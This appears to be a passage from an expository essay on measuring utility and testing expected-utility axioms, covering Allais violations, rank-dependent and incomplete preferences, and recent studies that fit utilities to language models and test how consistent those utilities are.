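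Even if we knew the probabilities with which a player chooses her strategies, they might reflect the other player's payoffs rather than her own. Someone who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the strategies she uses, so her own payoffs don't determine how often she uses each one. In Apt's game, Row plays T with probability 5/6, which makes Column indifferent between L and M. If Row's payoff at (T,L) rose from 3 to 3.5, Row would still play T with probability 5/6, but Column would play L 44% of the time instead of 40%.

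Ariel Rubinstein, and later Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, doubted that we can get reliable data on preferences over mixed strategies. O'Callaghan explains in *Context and Decision* that they doubted this because when we see a player take a pure action, we can't tell whether it is part of a larger mixed strategy. O'Callaghan adds that a player who gains nothing from keeping an opponent guessing has no reason to form preferences over her own mixed strategies.

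Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore ask only how she ranks her pure actions under different beliefs about what the opponent will do. To get expected utility from such rankings, they assume that for any four actions, each of the 24 possible strict orders occurs under some belief. This is a very strong assumption. If the opponent has only two actions, a belief is a single probability, and the expected utility of each of the player's actions, plotted against that probability, is a straight line. Four lines cross at most six times, so at most seven of the 24 orders can occur.

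O'Callaghan avoids this assumption by asking for preferences over pairs of an action and a belief. A planner might say she would rather evacuate a town when the chance of a flood is 1/2 than do nothing when it is 1/4. She never has to consider evacuating with some probability. But she can't choose the chance of a flood, so we can't observe this preference in her decisions, just as we never see the first car choose between (A,A) and (A,B).

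Lehtinen gives two reasons why players' choices in a game can't define their payoffs. If the theory is right, we see only equilibrium play, and players never get to choose from among all the outcomes. He is arguing against Ken Binmore, who interprets payoffs as revealed preferences. In the example, Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk. Adam gets 3 if both play Dove, 2 if both play Hawk, 4 if only he plays Hawk, and 1 if only Eve does.

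Binmore answers that the payoffs come from simpler decisions outside the game. We ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. He would play Hawk, so we give that outcome a larger payoff than the one in which both play Dove. We then ask the same question with Eve choosing Hawk. Lehtinen objects that Adam doesn't know Eve's choice when he plays, so these questions are about a different game. If we may ask about choices that Adam never faces, we may also ask whether he prefers two Doves to two Hawks, which he does.

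For testing agreement, which choices we ask about matters much more than whether choices define payoffs or only give evidence of them. Binmore's two questions establish that 4 is more than 3 and that 2 is more than 1, but they leave open whether Adam wants Eve to play Dove. Lehtinen's extra question begins to settle that. A standard gamble over all four outcomes would settle it completely, if Adam cares about the outcomes in the same way outside the game.

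### When independence fails

A standard gamble measures utility only if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms. The best-known violations concern independence. Maurice Allais described them in 1953, using choices like those over 2 and 10 million dollars. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later tested a simpler version:

- 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000

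*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% of the subjects chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, while 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has utility 0, expected utility favours 3,000 in the first choice when $u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$ and in the second when $0.25\,u(3000)>0.2\,u(4000)$. These inequalities are equivalent, so nobody who maximises expected utility prefers 3,000 in the first choice and 4,000 in the second.

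The two choices also give different measurements of the same utility. Suppose 4,000 has utility 1. For somebody with the majority's preferences, the utility of 3,000 appears to be above 0.8 in the first choice and below 0.8 in the second. If we gave the agent one choice and the principal the other, they might seem to disagree even if their preferences were identical.

McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that random errors could explain much of this evidence. The difference in expected utility between the options is a quarter as large in the second choice, so errors affect that choice more. With normally distributed errors, a person who takes 3,000 in 80% of the first choices would take the 25% chance of 3,000 in only about 58% of the second ones. This drop looks like Allais's effect without violating independence. When they asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between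 them, they found no systematic effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that under the usual models, such errors can move choice frequencies towards 50%, but not past it. They therefore count an experiment as showing a violation only if the majority switches sides, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% showed a switch in Allais's direction and 7% a switch in the opposite direction. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures were 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the difference to the choice of prizes and probabilities. In their simulation, a person whose preferences violate independence showed the effect in only 383 of 3,645 pairs of choices.

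This test can go wrong when it combines different people. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the safer option in both choices and 40% prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer option err half the time in the second choice only, and the others err half the time in the first choice only, 80% take the safer option in the first choice and 30% in the second. These shares are close to what Kahneman and Tversky found, even though everyone's underlying preferences in this example satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that a test that allows for such errors detects almost no violations. In simulations where preferences did violate expected utility, it detected the violation 3 times in 10,000, compared with 9,727 for the majority test.

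Small violations of the axioms may not matter much. According to *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025), changing the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile Allais's choices with independence. The paper also proves that if someone's choices approximately satisfy the axioms, a function that describes those choices is close to some expected utility function.

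We could also describe the outcomes in more detail. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) lets an outcome include what the person would have got from the option she turned down. Getting nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 is then a different outcome from getting nothing after refusing a 25% chance of it, and the majority's choices no longer violate independence. But three prizes now produce nine outcomes, so there are more utilities to measure.

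### The same utility function, different preferences

*Rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, keeps the outcomes as they are and drops independence. A person has a utility function $u$ and a *weighting function* $w$, which rises from $w(0)=0$ to $w(1)=1$. We list the outcomes from best to worst, and let $P_k$ be the probability of getting one of the best $k$, with $P_0=0$. The value of a lottery is

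$$\sum_k\big(w(P_k)-w(P_{k-1})\big)\,u(s_k).$$

If $w(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. For a gamble between a prize and nothing, it is $w(p)$ times the utility of the prize.

Suppose two people both have a utility equal to the amount of money they get. One maximises expected utility and so prefers the 80% chance of 4,000, worth 3,200, to a certain 3,000. The other uses a weighting function from one of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations, in which 80% counts as about 68%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26%. This person values the 80% chance of 4,000 at only about 2,700 and so prefers the certain 3,000. In the second choice, this person values the 20% chance of 4,000 at about 1,020 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at about 880, and so prefers the chance of 4,000. Both choices match the majority's. The two people therefore disagree about the first choice even though they have the same utility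 function.

The exact test would find this pair's true utility functions equivalent. A standard gamble between 4,000 and nothing would correctly show that the two people disagree, but would make the disagreement look like a difference in utility. It would give 3,000 a utility of 0.75 for the first person and about 0.87 for the second, because the second person needs an 87% chance of 4,000 before giving up the certain 3,000. To compare such people properly, we have to measure their weighting functions as well as their utilities.

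### Lexicographic and incomplete preferences

If continuity fails, a standard gamble may never find an indifference probability. The person in Fishburn's penny example who refuses any risk of death prefers surviving with $1 for certain to a gamble between surviving with $2 and dying, whenever the chance of survival is below 100%. After seven questions we know only that the utility of surviving with $1 is above 0.992, and after twenty that it is above 0.999999. No finite number of questions can distinguish this person from someone who would accept a small enough risk.

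Her preferences are *lexicographic*, because money only breaks ties in the chance of survival. Let $f$ be her utility function for survival and $g$ her utility function for money. Another pair of functions represents the same preferences if

$$f'=a\,f+b,\qquad g'=c\,g+k\,f+d,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive. The number $k$ can be anything, because $g$ matters only between lotteries with the same expected $f$, and then the extra term cancels. For example, $g$ can give the three outcomes 2, 1 and 0, or 2, 1 and −100. If we applied the exact test to $g$ alone, we could conclude that two people with identical preferences disagree.

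Transitivity is harder to do without, since a utility function can't represent a cycle. Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found such violations mostly between options of nearly equal value, and found clear violations to be rare once the analysis allows for random errors.

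A person's preferences are incomplete if she can't compare some lotteries. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery she strictly prefers. But this function also ranks the lotteries she can't compare, so we can't recover her preferences from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, and they worked out when two sets represent the same preferences.

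To compare two sets, we take all non-negative weighted sums of the functions in each set, add any constant, and include the limits, which gives a *closed convex cone*. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when their cones are equal. The cone of a single function $u$ consists of all functions $a\,u+b$ with $a\ge 0$. For people who are not indifferent to everything, two such cones are equal exactly when one function is a positive affine transformation of the other, so the earlier uniqueness theorem is a special case.

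For example, suppose a traveller finds one journey at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for speed and for scenery. Her utility functions for speed and scenery are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), where the entries stand for journeys that are fast and scenic, fast and dull, slow and scenic, and slow and dull. Adding their sum, (2, 1, 1, 0), to the set doesn't change her preferences, because the sum is already in the cone. But replacing the scenery function with the sum does. She couldn't compare a fast, dull journey with a slow, scenic one before, but now she prefers the fast one, because it is better for speed and ties on the sum.

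Incompleteness is easy to miss when people have to choose, because they will pick something even if they can't compare the options. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from indifference. If the traveller were indifferent between the two journeys, making one slightly cheaper would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, it may not.

Incompleteness allows another reading of Allais's choices, which *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) attributes to Isaac Levi. Suppose 4,000 has utility 1 and someone's set includes utilities of both 0.7 and 0.9 for 3,000. She can't compare the options in either choice, so she doesn't violate independence whichever she takes. This makes the majority's choices permissible, but we need a further rule to explain why most people choose the safer option in one case and the riskier option in the other.

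### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models are convenient subjects because we can ask the same question many times without the model remembering its earlier answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, presented each pair in both orders, and counted the answers. They then fitted a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

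$$F\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $F(z)$ stands for the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$.

The fit improved as the models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also reported preferences nobody had intended. For example, the fitted utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

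Mazeika and colleagues note that choices between sure outcomes determine utilities only up to an increasing transformation. Their fitted utilities also give the sizes of differences, because the formula converts the frequency of a choice into a difference in utility. But those sizes depend on an assumption about random errors, not on preferences over lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked whether a lottery's fitted utility equalled the expected utility of its outcomes. The average error was smaller for larger models, so the fitted scale came closer to the one based on lotteries. The implied rate of ten lives to one needs more caution, because it also depends on fitting a logarithmic curve to the number of lives, and on such a curve a modest error in utility can multiply the rate.

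Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the main findings do not replicate if the model can also answer that it is indifferent. In their own survey experiments on five models, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Presenting each pair in both orders doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model that always picks the first option then gets a frequency of 50% for every pair, which looks exactly like indifference.

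Utilities fitted to one kind of choice may also fail to predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in the same way, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were explicitly asked for more effort, judges preferred that version 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

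Given this result, we can't assume that an agent whose stated choices match its principal's will also work towards what the principal wants. The fitted utilities may still be right, because a model might prefer an outcome without believing that the sponsor exists or that extra effort would help.

### Testing the axioms on language models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid the problem of unobserved probabilities. A language model gives each possible next word or symbol a score, called a *logit*, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. In models whose inner workings are public, we can read these scores directly. If options A and B have scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, the odds of choosing A over B are

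$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{(u_A-u_B)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. If A's score is higher by 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. So even these frequencies have an arbitrary unit, which depends on a setting that the user can change. They also describe how the output is generated, and are not a strategy that the model adopted to keep an opponent guessing.

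Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. Every model was risk-averse, to varying degrees. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive and changed smoothly as the returns and risks changed. But moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of its preference between the other two. These effects usually left the order of the options unchanged except when the model was nearly indifferent. A standard gamble is designed to find the point of indifference, so it is especially vulnerable to them.

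*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. It also studied one small reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The model treated probabilities almost as stated and its utility for money was close to linear, so it nearly maximised expected value. But when the prompt asked it to express fear, it refused almost every gamble.

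Other models' choices are further from maximizing expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models tested preferred a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which weights probabilities and treats losses differently from gains, was the best fit for eight of the nine, though the models showed only weak and inconsistent aversion to losses. When models weight probabilities, the earlier problem returns, because two models may have the same utility for money and still choose differently.

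These studies measure a model's own choices. Ford and colleagues instead tested whether models can estimate another person's utilities, which matters if a model is to act for someone who has only described what she wants. They gave six models short descriptions of users' preferences over flights, apartments and hotel rooms, then asked how much the user would pay for one item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If a user would pay $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both have the same price, the second room's price should have to rise by $60 to make the two offers equally good.

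For each model, Ford and colleagues looked for dollar values that would fit all its average answers. They allowed any value for each item, and assumed only that paying a dollar more makes an offer worse by a dollar. No model's answers were consistent with a single set of values across all the tests. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons.

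An agent that relied on these answers could therefore choose differently for the same principal depending on the wording of the question. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent when they state what they would pay. So we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the principals they represent, or which kind of question gets answers closer to what those principals want.
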